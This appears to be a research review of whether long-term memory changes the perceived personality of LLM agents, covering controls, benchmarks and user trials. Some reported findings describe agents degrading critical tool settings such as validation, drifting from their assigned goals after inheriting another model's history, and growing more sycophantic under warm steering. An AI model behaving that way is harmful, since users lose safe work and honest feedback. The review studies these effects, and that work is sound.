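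The donor's memory did change the recipients' perceived personality, but the cause is unclear. The donor's experiences may have contributed nothing, and the memory may only have preserved a character that the donor's persona prompt had specified from the start. Several controls could test whether the experiences mattered.

For comparison, an investigator could use the existing ten repeated worlds and give an agent the notes that the same persona wrote in another world. The author and model would be the same and only the history would differ, so a shift larger than the noise floor would have to come from what happened in that world or from chance in what the agent recorded. If these exchanges had little effect while the authoritarian memory had a large one, the author's persona would be the better explanation for the large effect.

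A third, neutral agent would allow a more direct test. It could write notes about the donor's conversations, while the donor wrote notes about the neutral agent's conversations. The recipient would then receive either the donor's experiences in the neutral agent's words or the neutral agent's experiences in the donor's words. Notes from an uninvolved agent can serve as a baseline only if they cover similar subjects.

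*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026), a study of personalisation, shows how much subject matter can distort such a comparison. A language model sorted news articles into categories with the help of a user's earlier articles. Replacing that history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. The loss was 3.6 points with a similar user's history, and 0.9 with a history assembled from other people's articles to match the categories and content. Most of the apparent effect of a particular person's history therefore came from its topics. In an exchange between agents, notes about tax law could likewise make the recipient sound drier than notes about a festival would, whoever wrote them.

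Another comparison uses shuffled memories. Mixing entries from many agents keeps the format and typical subjects but removes any single author. The donor's real memory should therefore move the recipient closer to the donor than the mixture does. Putting the donor's own entries in random order tests whether their sequence matters. Such controls can overturn a conclusion. In *ContextEcho*, a study of long programming sessions, shuffled text changed the models' manner about as much as the real session did.

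The last control keeps the facts and removes the style. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tried something similar with transcripts of past work. One model completed the early sessions of a long task, such as buying six compatible products, and another took over with the first model's history. Working alone, the small model Qwen3.5-4B used 3.8 words per product search and the larger Qwen3.5-27B used 8.2. The table shows how far each model's search length moved towards the other's after it inherited the other's history.

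| Form of the history | Small model towards large | Large model towards small |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 94% | 85% |
| Transcript without the reasoning | 44% | 70% |
| Summary | −17% | 46% |

Full transcripts transferred the habit almost completely. With summaries, the small model kept its short queries, but the large model still moved nearly halfway. This fits the earlier evidence that agents copy a style from text more readily than they infer one from facts.

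But the small model also succeeded less often when it inherited summaries of the larger model's history instead of the full transcripts. Its success rate across three kinds of task fell from 28.6% to 14.7%. Choi and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop came from missing information and how much from missing examples of good practice. An investigator who rewrites an agent's notes in neutral prose should therefore quiz the recipient on the contents, to check that both versions convey the same facts. The rewriting model also has its own style, so two different models should do the rewriting.

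### Cross the model as well

The same data can also be decomposed by model instead of persona. Converted from the shares above, the small model used about 7.9 words per search when given the large model's full transcript, and the large model used about 4.5 when given the small model's. On average, the history accounts for 3.9 words of the 4.4-word difference between the two models, and the model reading it accounts for 0.5.

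Other habits transferred less easily. When the large model inherited the small model's transcripts, its number of searches per session moved only 25% of the way toward the small model's. These results also concern working habits rather than personality traits, and the models received whole transcripts, which are much easier to copy than an agent's condensed notes.

Models differ in how strongly another agent's history affects them. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested several models in a simulated stock market, where they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had strayed from its instruction to maximise profit. The newer models had kept to this goal when they managed the whole simulation themselves. After the takeover, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally strayed from it as the older model had, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it.

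Models also differed in how they weighed instructions against history. Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system prompt after fifteen steps, so that each model's instructions conflicted with its record. Qwen3-235B kept pursuing the old goal, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did too when it reasoned first. Goals are not personality traits, but this result is a reason not to generalise from the authoritarian transplants, which used one model. Persona and memory had nearly equal influence there, but the persona might have clearly more influence in a model that follows its system prompt more strictly.

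Testing all eight combinations of two models, two personas and two memories lets an investigator estimate the effect of memory separately for each pairing of model and persona, and check whether it at least has the same direction in every case. The notes in a memory may also keep the writing style of the model that wrote them, just as they keep its persona. If Claude wrote one memory and GPT wrote the other, an apparent effect of experience could come from the difference in their writing styles. The simplest precaution is to have the same model write both memories and then test each memory in both models.

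## Tell a change of personality from knowledge about the user

Ben's copy of Robin answers in two sentences, and its notes record that Ben wants two sentences at most. Removing the notes, or giving them to another agent, could show that they shorten the answers. But those experiments can't show whether Robin has become a terse agent or has only learned what Ben likes, which would be personalisation.

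### Three kinds of change and their tests

Memory can change which facts an agent recalls, such as the name of a user's dog. It can make the agent adapt to one user's wishes, so that it keeps its answers short for that user. It can also change the agent's general manner, so that it gives everyone short answers on every topic. Only this last change is trait-like, because a trait has to appear in different situations.

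An investigator can tell a change of personality from knowledge about the user by varying the question, the user and the task. The table shows whether the effect of memory should persist in each test.

| What memory changed | Ben asks about something outside the notes | Another user asks the same question | Other users set quite different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | No | No | No |
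| Adaptation to Ben | Yes | No | No |
| General manner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For a user u and a task k, the difference is

D(u, k) = T(M; u, k) − T(N; u, k)

where T is again the average trait score, M the real memory and N the neutral text. A memory effect is trait-like if D has the same sign and exceeds the noise floor for most users and tasks. If it holds for new users but only on one kind of task, it is closer to a habit.

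The subtraction is necessary because an agent's manner depends on the user and the topic even when its memory is empty. For example, a terse user may get terse answers. *Chameleon LLMs* (Xing, Niu and Srivastava, 2025) had GPT-4o mini play users with strong personalities, such as "chronically cynical", in conversations with seven chatbots that had no persona instructions. The chatbots filled in a Big Five questionnaire before the conversation and again after ten turns from each side, with the conversation still in the prompt. The more agreeable the user, the more the chatbot's agreeableness tended to rise (an average correlation of 0.38). The correlation was 0.34 for conscientiousness, and the effect was weakest for emotional stability.

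Topics can have a large effect too. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* measures traits from the internal activity of one model, Gemma-2-27B. When the simulated users had no assigned personality, the topic explained 53–64% of the variation in the model's traits. Creative writing and politics fell at opposite ends of a scale from agreeable to antagonistic. If Robin seems colder when discussing politics than when helping with a poem, the topic alone may explain the difference. Each task therefore needs its own comparison with neutral notes.

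### Notes appear where they don't belong

An investigator could take the unrelated questions from *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personalised agents. It includes general questions that an agent should answer without using the user's preferences.

*OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark, found that memory systems retrieve notes even for questions unrelated to them, and that models then attend too much to those notes. If an agent answers an unrelated question differently with memory than without it, the difference may therefore come from facts that the harness should have left out. Answers with memory also contained more expressions of agreement and deference, a change in manner that notes about any user might produce.

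For the test with a different user, the investigator has to load Ben's notes and state in the prompt that someone else, say Cara, is now the user. Otherwise, an ordinary assistant will assume that the notes describe Cara. Her messages should be of ordinary length and express no preferences about style.

Separating Ben's preferences from Robin's other experience would also help. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a memory shared between users that keeps reusable experience apart from each user's preferences. With a memory like that, an investigator could remove Ben's preferences and see whether the remaining experience still makes Robin terse.

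### Private habits and professional tools

The clearest evidence that notes about a user can influence unrelated work comes from agents that use tools. When an agent calls a tool, it has to choose the tool's settings, such as how thoroughly to check data before merging two product catalogues. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether notes about a user's private life affect such choices.

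The study used 105 scenarios in seven professional fields, from healthcare to marketing. The notes in each scenario reflected one of five tendencies: impatience, frugality, minimalism, a relaxed attitude to risk, or a dislike of supervision. One note described a man who eats so fast that waiters ask whether something was wrong with the food. Each model chose the settings under three conditions: with no memory, with notes like these, and with neutral notes of the same format and length.

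The researchers then counted how many of the critical settings were worse with memory than without it. In the catalogue scenario, one model with notes about an impatient user changed the validation from comprehensive to quick and the duplicate search from deep to fuzzy, but left the backup on. Two of the three critical settings were therefore worse, a degradation rate of 0.67.

The eight models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had average rates of 0.38 to 0.83 with the notes about personal tendencies and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral notes. The effect persisted when the notes reached the model through three common memory systems instead of directly through the prompt.

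These rates show how large the effect can get, not how often it occurs, because a language model rewrote each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the most successful version. Some notes also shared words with the tool's settings. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers replaced each scenario's notes with those written for another scenario with the same tendency. The effect was then 85% of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4, so the shared wording contributed, especially in GPT-5.4, but wasn't the only cause.

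### An impatient agent or a misread user?

This drift looks like a trait. It crosses from private life into seven unrelated fields, and the settings change in the direction that the tendency suggests, much as an impatient person might both eat quickly and skip validation. The notes also moved the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B in the same direction as explicit instructions to show a tendency such as impatience or frugality. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases.

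But the notes describe the user, so the model may take them as hints about how this person would want the job done. In that case, it has misapplied what it knows about the user and is not itself impatient. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) similarly interprets over-personalisation as a failure to infer what the user intends when irrelevant memories enter the prompt. Memory systems make this mistake easier. Dabas and colleagues found that they often removed the personal context from a preference and stored the preference as a general directive.

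The internal evidence fits both a model that has taken on the tendency and one that treats a note as an instruction. The researchers found the direction by giving the model explicit instructions, so both should move in that direction.

Another experiment is weak evidence against a simple misreading. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to judge the relevance of each note and ignore the irrelevant ones, its degradation rate fell from 0.50 to 0.33. The rate with neutral notes was 0.07, so about 60% of the excess remained. However, the model may be bad at judging relevance.

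A better test would keep the agent's notes about the fast eater but have his colleague, whom the notes don't mention, ask for the catalogue merge. If the agent still chooses quick validation, it has carried the tendency over to somebody else's work. If it returns to comprehensive validation, the tendency depended on what it knew about the fast eater. Dabas and colleagues did not run this comparison. Each of their scenarios also involved only one tool call, so they can't show whether an agent with such notes is hasty across a whole day's work.

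### Trait scores after a divorce, or in a bar

If experience gives agents personalities, events should change their traits. Yu and colleagues tested this with PTCBench, which places models in twelve contexts and compares their Big Five scores before and after. Six contexts are life events, such as divorce, graduation and job loss, and six are locations, such as a bar, a campus and a vehicle.

Some scores changed by more than 10 points on scales with a maximum of 60. After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by more than 12. For the agent framework AutoGen, conscientiousness fell by 16 to 18 points after a job loss or a graduation.

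The results for different locations make it hard to interpret these shifts as changes of personality. AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations, more than after a job loss. A person may behave differently in a bar, but someone whose conscientiousness drops whenever they enter a new place hasn't developed a new trait. The questionnaire prompts also told the models to consider the context, so the scores may mostly reflect how well they followed that instruction.

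The effect also seemed to depend on the starting personality. In GPT-4o-mini, divorce raised neuroticism by up to 6.2 points when the persona prompt specified a low level, and lowered it by 2.7 when the prompt specified a high one. The limits of the scale offer a simpler explanation than individual differences in response to the same event, since the high-neuroticism persona already scored about 55 out of 60 and had little room to rise.

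### BFI-Adapt: one hundred personas, eleven events

*Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful version of this experiment. Its benchmark, BFI-Adapt, uses 100 personas that combine two genders, five world regions and ten personality types. Each persona fills in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. Then, in a fresh conversation, it learns of an event, such as a promotion or a chronic illness, writes a short reflection and fills in the questionnaire again. The earlier answers are not in the prompt, so the model can't copy them. As in PTCBench, the event comes from the current conversation, not from stored notes.

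Eight models also repeated the questionnaire with no event in between, which showed how much each model's scores vary by chance. On a scale from 1 to 5, their scores changed by 0.03 to 0.08 points on average without an event and by 0.10 to 0.24 with one. The change with an event exceeded the chance variation in all eight models, but it was small, equivalent to moving one or two answers by a single point. Rewording the events usually did not change the direction of the shift.

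After three unrelated questions about scheduling, the weather and office supplies, 63% to 85% of the clear changes still had the same direction, so the effect was not limited to the next answer. This is little evidence that the changes last, however, because the event and the reflection were still in the prompt.

Agreement with behaviour was much weaker. The personas also chose what to do in ten practical scenarios, and the researchers compared the changes in these choices with the changes in questionnaire scores. The correlations ranged from 0.003 to 0.105, and only three of the eight models had a correlation clearly above zero. These correlations are very weak even for a coarse measure with just two scenarios per trait, and they fit the earlier finding by Han and colleagues that persona prompts change self-ratings more than behaviour.

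### Why uniform change counts against individuality

The personas began with clearly different personalities but responded to events in much the same way. In the main experiment with eleven models, their starting scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, while the changes after an event had a median standard deviation of 0.19. Gender and world region made no measurable difference.

Wang and colleagues compare the 0.19 with a human range of 0.5 to 0.8 and conclude that the models compress individual variation three- to fourfold. The comparison is rough because the human range appears to measure how much people differ in a trait, not how much their changes in it differ. Even without the comparison, the similarity among the personas is clear.

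A shift that every agent shares can't create an individual. If two agents score a and b on a trait, and an event adds c to both, the difference between them is

(a + c) − (b + c) = a − b

The event changed both agents' scores but not the distance between them, so any individuality they have still comes from their persona prompts.

Ana's and Ben's agents could diverge because they go through different events, even if every agent responds to a given event in the same way. This requires different events to have sufficiently different effects, and in BFI-Adapt they often did not. For the median model, across all eleven events, from marriage to unemployment, more personas became more conscientious than less, and more became less open than more open. Even after retirement, most of the personas that changed became more conscientious, although research on people finds a decline in conscientiousness.

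Neuroticism was the main exception, as it tended to rise after divorce, illness, unemployment and childbirth, and to fall after the other events. A history of bad news could therefore distinguish one agent from another, at least on a questionnaire. But for conscientiousness and openness, the models seem to apply the same general pattern of change after a major event in almost every case.

These results don't rule out individual development through richer memories. Each event was a sentence or two, worded the same for every persona, whereas months of notes contain far more detail. The transplants by Alisch and colleagues show that a whole memory can change an agent's personality much more, although an agent with an extreme persona had written that memory.

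### Knowing a preference without acting on it

An agent can also remember something about its user and behave as if it didn't. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions a peanut allergy in an email the agent is polishing. The agent stores the allergy, but in a later session it recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

They tested each of 1,000 preferences in two ways. One question asked directly about the preference ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"), and a separate task required the agent to take it into account without a reminder, such as planning a spring picnic. The utilisation rate is the share of recalled preferences that the agent also acted on:

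utilisation = (recalled and acted on) / (all recalled)

The best of 16 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its prompt, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16% with the whole history in its prompt and on 55% with Mem0, a system that condenses conversations into separate facts. The form of a memory can therefore greatly affect behaviour. The systems acted least often on preferences related to health and therapy.

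The exact figures depend on the scoring, in which a language model judged whether the agent's answer with memory reflected the preference better than its answer without memory. If the picnic plan made without memory already suited somebody with a pollen allergy, an equally good plan made with memory could count as a failure.

Feng and colleagues also examined 722 cases in which Mem0 recalled a preference but did not act on it. Putting the original conversation into the prompt fixed 31% of them, so retrieval had been the problem. Stating the preference explicitly fixed another 53%, which means the model had not extracted it from the conversation. In the remaining 16%, the model did not follow the preference even when it was stated explicitly.

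Together with the tool experiments, this shows that the contents of a memory predict behaviour poorly. An agent may apply a note about fast eating to a product catalogue and ignore a note about peanuts when it recommends dinner. Asking Robin whether Ben likes short answers would therefore measure only recall. Unchanged behaviour is also ambiguous. If Robin answers Cara at length, it may have correctly restricted Ben's preference to Ben, or the harness may not have retrieved the note. The investigator has to check whether the prompt contained it.

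### A decision rule for a terse agent

Suppose that, after three months with Ben, Robin's answers have become much shorter. An investigator can work through five steps, stopping as soon as one explains the change:

1. Send Ben's usual messages to a copy with neutral notes. If its answers are just as short, Robin is mirroring Ben's messages and memory isn't responsible.
2. Have Ben ask about something outside the notes, in a message of ordinary length. If the gap between real and neutral notes falls within the noise floor, memory has changed only what Robin says about familiar subjects.
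3. Have Cara send the same message. If the gap closes, Robin has adapted to Ben.
4. Have Cara set several quite different tasks. If the gap closes on most of them, Robin has a habit limited to one kind of work.
5. Remove every line that states a preference about length, and repeat the test with Cara. If the gap closes now, Robin was applying Ben's instructions to somebody else. If it remains, the change is trait-like.

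The following results are invented. Robin's answers to Ben's usual messages are clearly shorter with the real notes, so step 1 doesn't explain the change. The table gives the average answer length in words for the next three steps. Two averages can differ by up to 12 words by chance.

| User and request | Ben's notes | Neutral notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben: why did my loaf come out flat? | 30 | 95 | −65 |
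| Cara: why did my loaf come out flat? | 88 | 95 | −7 |
| Cara: plan a weekend trip | 205 | 210 | −5 |
| Cara: help with a condolence letter | 172 | 168 | +4 |

The rule stops at step 3. The logs show that Ben's notes were in the prompt when Cara wrote, so a retrieval failure doesn't explain the longer answers she got. Robin has learned to be brief with Ben, but its general manner hasn't changed. Ben may still think Robin is terse, because he never sees how it answers Cara.

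## Ask users who do not know which agent remembers

Ben is the only person who talks to his copy of Robin, so his impression of it matters even if tests with Cara show that the copy is terse only with him. But Ben knows that Robin keeps notes about him. If he expects an agent with a memory to have more character, he may report more character regardless of how the agent behaves. A trial can remedy this by randomly choosing which users get an agent with a memory and not telling them which kind they have.

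### What the trial has to keep apart

People who choose an agent because it remembers them may already like such agents more than other people do. Random assignment removes this difference, apart from chance. As in an ablation, the agent without memory should have the same system prompt as the one with memory, and neutral notes of the same length in place of the memories. The researchers should also test each persona with and without memory. A memory effect of three points on a friendliness scale is hard to judge without knowing how much changing the persona shifts the score.

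Researchers can only partly conceal which agent remembers, because an agent that asks how Tuesday's interview went reveals that it has a memory. They can avoid announcing the conditions and can ask users afterwards what they noticed. They shouldn't analyse only the users who didn't notice, because those users may differ from the rest in attention or interest.

The questionnaire needs separate questions about whether the agent seemed to remember, what it is like, and how close the user feels to it. Users don't always notice an agent's memory. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of chatbots for managing stress, both versions received summaries of earlier chats, and one also had a memory informed by data from a wearable device. A participant with the simpler version still wished that it "had longitudinal memory" and looked for patterns in past conversations.

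Users can also notice that an agent remembers without seeing much personality in it. Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf (2025), in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory*, gave seven people an agent with a memory and a user profile for five days. All four who finished mentioned its recall of earlier conversations, but three users criticised its replies as long and generic. With so few people and no comparison group, the pilot shows only that the two impressions can occur together.

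To measure the traits, users can fill in the observer version of a Big Five questionnaire about their agent. This works in practice. In *Implicit Perception of Differences between NLP‐Produced and Human‐Produced Language*, 20 people rated the participants in eight human chats and eight chats by Google's older chatbot Meena on the Big Five. Their ratings of agreeableness varied more for the chatbot than for the humans. The trial should repeat the questionnaire at fixed intervals, since a single rating can't show that an impression is stable.

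### Four weeks with a warm or cold agent

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial to cross persona with memory. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census in age, gender and race, to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the final session.

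The researchers set the persona with a steering vector and not with a prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector v is another list of the same length, which the software adds to the activations at one layer:

a′ = a + λv

Here a is the original activations, and λ sets the strength and direction of the change. To find v, Kirk and colleagues used thousands of pairs of replies, where one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the avoidant ones more likely. With λ = +1, the model (Llama 3.1 70B) was warm and sociable, expressed emotions and claimed experiences of its own. With λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and with λ = 0 it behaved as usual.

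Steering has an advantage over a persona prompt in a long trial, because users can't easily change the model's style by asking. The researchers simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, for example by telling the model to act more like a tool. Models with persona prompts moved 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved less than 0.25.

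The trial randomly assigned each participant to one of five values of λ from −1 to +1, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to an AI with or without memory. When the AI had memory, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, and the summaries were added to the system prompt from the second day on. They covered facts about the user, the user's preferences and emotions, the AI's earlier advice, and anything the AI had said about its own identity. The AI could therefore keep a trait it had claimed on an earlier day, such as being a keen gardener, which makes the trial more relevant to personality than a test of personalisation alone would be.

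The table gives the effects on scales from 0 to 100. The persona effect is the difference between the warm versions (λ above 0) and the cold ones (λ below 0).

| Users' rating of the AI | Effect of memory | Effect of warm persona |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed to remember earlier conversations | +50.6 | +13.2 (users without memory) |
| More like a friend than a tool | +2.98 | +14.48 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +4.53 | +11.01 |
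| Engaging | No clear effect | +7.40 |
| Likeable | No clear effect | +5.44 |
| Helpful | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Users noticed the memory. They rated the AI with memory 83.6 on average for seeming to remember, and the AI without it 33.0. But memory moved their ratings of the AI only about 3 points towards "friend" (95% interval 0.5 to 5.5), while the persona moved them almost five times as far.

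That ratio overstates the persona's effect relative to memory's, because it compares warm versions with cold ones, while the memory comparison is between having memory and not having it. If ratings rose in a straight line with λ, going from the ordinary model to the warm versions would raise them by about half of 14.48, or about 7 points, which is still more than twice the effect of memory. But the relationship is curved, and the AI seemed most like a friend at λ = 0.5, not at the warmest setting.

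The steering changed sycophancy as well as warmth. In the researchers' tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Some users may have called the AI a friend because it agreed with them.

### A warm manner can pass for memory

The 13.2 points in the first row of the table came from people whose AI had no memory. A warm manner alone made the AI seem to know them better, with about a quarter of the effect of a real memory. Kirk and colleagues suggest this illusion may explain why adding a real memory made so little difference.

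The illusion also weakens evidence from interviews with companion users. A user who says a companion remembers them and has a distinct identity may have inferred both from its warmth. Perceived memory and perceived personality would then correlate even among agents that store nothing, so a trial has to compare users by the memory their agent actually had, not the memory they believed it had.

Memory's influence also didn't grow noticeably as the summaries accumulated. Users had formed a view of the AI as tool or friend by the end of the first week, and their ratings showed no significant trend afterwards. If the AI's character developed gradually from shared history, the gap between the AIs with and without memory should have widened. However, users gave their first weekly rating after several days with memory, so the trial could have missed an early effect.

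Other impressions did change, although the persona stayed constant. In the first session, users rated the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Users had tired slightly of the warm AI and come to like the cold one more than they had at first. A trial with a single session would have greatly overstated the warm persona's lasting appeal.

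The trial has several limits as a test of perceived personality. A rating between tool and friend describes a relationship more than a trait, and the question about consciousness concerned AI assistants in general. The reported memory effects are averages over all five values of λ, so they don't show whether memory has a larger effect when the AI is already warm. The main paper also doesn't mention concealing the memory condition from participants.

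### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots and told them which one only after the study. The analysis covers 992 people who each had five conversations of 15 to 20 minutes on consecutive days. They discussed relationships with other people, such as how to set boundaries or plan a difficult conversation.

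The first chatbot started afresh every day. The second received a summary of all previous conversations, which a model updated overnight. The third had no memory of the conversations but received a profile of the user, based on a long questionnaire about personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. The third is a useful control that the Oxford trial lacked, because it had information about the user but no shared history with them.

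Compared with users of the forgetful chatbot, users of the memory version rated their chatbot as more personalised by 0.67 standard deviations, and users of the questionnaire version by 0.79. The table shows how close participants felt to their chatbot, on a scale of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles.

| Chatbot | Average closeness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 4.16 |
| Memory of conversations | 4.18 |
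| Questionnaire profile | 4.22 |

The differences are negligible. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval of about −0.23 to +0.28 points for the effect of memory. Closeness grew in every group, by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 over the five days. Users also came to see all three chatbots as more competent and useful. Someone who talked only to the version with memory could easily have credited the memory for closeness that also grew without it.

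At the end, participants rated the chatbot on scales such as unfriendly to friendly, unkind to kind and unpleasant to pleasant, which were the closest the ratings came to measuring a personality trait. Memory changed the combined score by −0.03 on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval of about −0.11 to +0.05. If memory made the chatbot seem more agreeable on average, the effect was tiny.

### The prompts differed too

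The chatbots differed in their system prompts as well as in memory, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory. The prompt for both personalised versions included a long set of instructions on using personal information, such as to weave in details subtly and not to mention having a summary. It also included an instruction to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, which the chatbot without memory did not have. That instruction is about manner, so it belongs to the persona prompt.

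After the first session, users of the version with memory were less willing to act on its advice than users of the version without memory, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale. Memory can't have caused this difference, because there was nothing yet to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suggest the difference in prompts as a possible explanation.

The prompts could therefore have hidden a small benefit of memory by making the chatbot less appealing in some other way. The day-to-day change is a partial check on this, because the instructions stayed the same while the memory grew. On the first day, users felt only 0.05 points less close to the memory version than to the version without memory. Closeness to the memory version then grew by 0.03 points more per session, or about 0.12 by the fifth day, with a margin of error of roughly 0.24, so a large hidden effect is unlikely.

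Comparing the two personalised versions avoids most of the problem, because they shared nearly all their instructions. Users felt no closer to the chatbot that remembered their conversations than to the one given their questionnaire answers, so shared history had no detectable effect on closeness beyond that of knowing about the user.

Memory did seem to change what users said. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers counted more personal disclosures each day with every chatbot, but the number grew faster with the memory version, by 0.25 per session compared with 0.16. If the pattern is real, it could eventually change the chatbot's manner, because what users say goes into the next summary. Five days may be too short for that to happen.

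The two trials are compatible, although a small social effect of memory appeared in only one of them. In the DeepMind trial, the margin of error for closeness was about a quarter of a point on a scale with a range of six, or about 4% of the range. In the Oxford trial, the effect of memory on friend-likeness was 3% of the scale. The questions differed, but the DeepMind researchers could easily have missed an effect that small.

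### Robots that recall a favourite dish

Smaller experiments with robots have found larger effects. For *Not Forgotten* (Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues, 2026), 43 people, mostly students, listed six personal details on a form, such as their favourite comfort food. A week later, each watched two videos of a humanoid robot head called Kim answering the same six prompts. In one video Kim suggested ordering pizza, while in the other it suggested the viewer's own favourite, such as ramen, and added that the viewer had mentioned it.

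| Rating of Kim (1 to 7) | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 3.07 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 3.21 | 4.09 |
| Likeable | 3.81 | 4.28 |
| Friendly | 5.00 | 5.33 |

Memory raised the average of these four ratings by 0.6 standard deviations. The differences in warmth and trustworthiness were clear, but the difference in friendliness could be due to chance. Ratings of how alive, self-directed, creepy or weird the robot seemed didn't change significantly either.

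Here memory did change a perceived trait, possibly without changing Kim's tone. Remembering what someone likes to eat is considerate, so viewers may take recall as evidence of warmth. The tests that score an agent's manner on unrelated subjects would not detect this effect. It would still count as an influence of memory on perceived personality, but it would make every agent with a good memory seem somewhat warmer, so it would not distinguish Ana's copy of Robin from Ben's.

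Differences between the studies may explain why Kim seemed warmer and the DeepMind chatbot didn't. Kim announced what it remembered, whereas the chatbot had instructions to be discreet. Kim's viewers also saw both versions, so they could compare it directly with the forgetful robot, which few people can do in daily life. In the DeepMind trial, each person used one chatbot for a week and discussed their own affairs with it, which is much closer to how people use an assistant.

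Kim's advantage also depends on what viewers are asked. In *How to express social presence*, another study of the same robot, viewers rated how socially present Kim seemed. The average was 2.74 out of 5 with memory and 2.68 without.

### Fifteen viewers per comparison

In *M2HRI*, Hasan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested personality and memory separately in a system that runs two small humanoid robots. They divided 105 people into seven groups of 15. All watched recorded conversations between a person and the two robots.

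One group watched videos of the robots with and without long-term memory. The robots' personality settings and the person's script were the same in both videos. Viewers rated the robots with memory about 2.5 points higher on recall, 2.7 higher on awareness of the person's preferences and 1.0 higher on how natural the conversation was. Hasan and colleagues did not ask this group about personality.

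Five other groups judged personality without comparing memory. Each group saw two robots, one set very high on one of the Big Five traits and the other set very low on it. Viewers had to identify the robot with the high setting, and guessing would have been right a third of the time.

| Trait | Viewers who identified the high robot |
|---|---|
| Openness | 14 of 15 |
| Extraversion | 14 of 15 |
| Agreeableness | 13 of 15 |
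| Neuroticism | 13 of 15 |
| Conscientiousness | 10 of 15 |

These groups are large enough to show that people can recognise an extreme persona from a short video, but too small for finer conclusions. For conscientiousness, the 95% interval around 10 out of 15 is 38% to 88%, so the true rate could be barely above guessing or nearly as high as for the other traits. With 15 people who each see both versions, the memory comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. Memory's effect on recall was far above that threshold, but any effect on perceived traits might well be below it.

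Another weakness is that everyone in a group watched the same recordings. A lucky joke or an awkward pause in one video could have influenced all 15 viewers, and adding more viewers would not fix this. The researchers also chose topics that would bring out each trait, such as the loss of a pet for neuroticism. A user's ordinary requests would give the robots fewer chances to show it.

### The trial that seems to be missing

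Nobody appears to have published a large trial that randomises memory and then has users rate their agent on the Big Five. Researchers have done each of these separately. *Vibe Check* (2025), for example, had 150 people plan a trip with an agent that had a low, medium or high level of personality, but it varied the persona, not the memory.

*An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* came closer, with a small experiment on a game character. About 30 people rated each of three versions. The average rating for natural reactions was 4.43 without memory, 4.89 with memory, and 5.71 when the model also worked out the character's emotions before replying. In groups of that size, chance could easily produce the difference between the first two ratings. As in *Elder-Sim*, the larger gain came from telling the model how to interpret events.

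Averages could hide the effect even in a large trial, as they did for the simulated traders in *FinPersona-Bench*, if memory made some agents more playful and others drier. Suppose that users' ratings of playfulness have a standard deviation of 0.80 without memory, and that memory makes half the agents 0.5 points more playful and the other half 0.5 points less. The average doesn't change at all, but the standard deviation rises to

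√(0.80² + 0.50²) = 0.94

The null result for friendliness in the DeepMind trial is therefore evidence that memory doesn't make chatbots friendlier in general. Memory may still have made some of them friendlier and others less friendly.

With around 330 people in each group, as in that trial, a rise in the spread of ratings from 0.80 to 0.94 would be clearly detectable, and the researchers could look for one in the data they already have. A wider spread would still be ambiguous, because some users may enjoy being remembered while others dislike it, which would make their ratings diverge even if all the agents behaved alike. An investigator can test whether users perceive a difference in the agents themselves by asking each user to recognise their own agent.

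### A hypothetical test: which Robin is yours?

The following test and its results are invented. A hundred people have each used a copy of Robin for three months. All the copies have the same weights and persona prompt. Cara, who is not mentioned in any copy's memory, then asks every copy the same ten questions, all on subjects its notes don't cover. Before each question, the investigator restores the copy's memory from a snapshot.

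An editor then removes any remembered facts from the answers, such as the name of a dog or Ana's Leaning Tower of Pine. Each user reads two edited transcripts in random order, one from their own copy and one from a stranger's, and guesses which is theirs. Because Cara asked the questions, users can't recognise their own messages, and nothing prompts a copy that has only learned to be brief with Ben to be brief with her.

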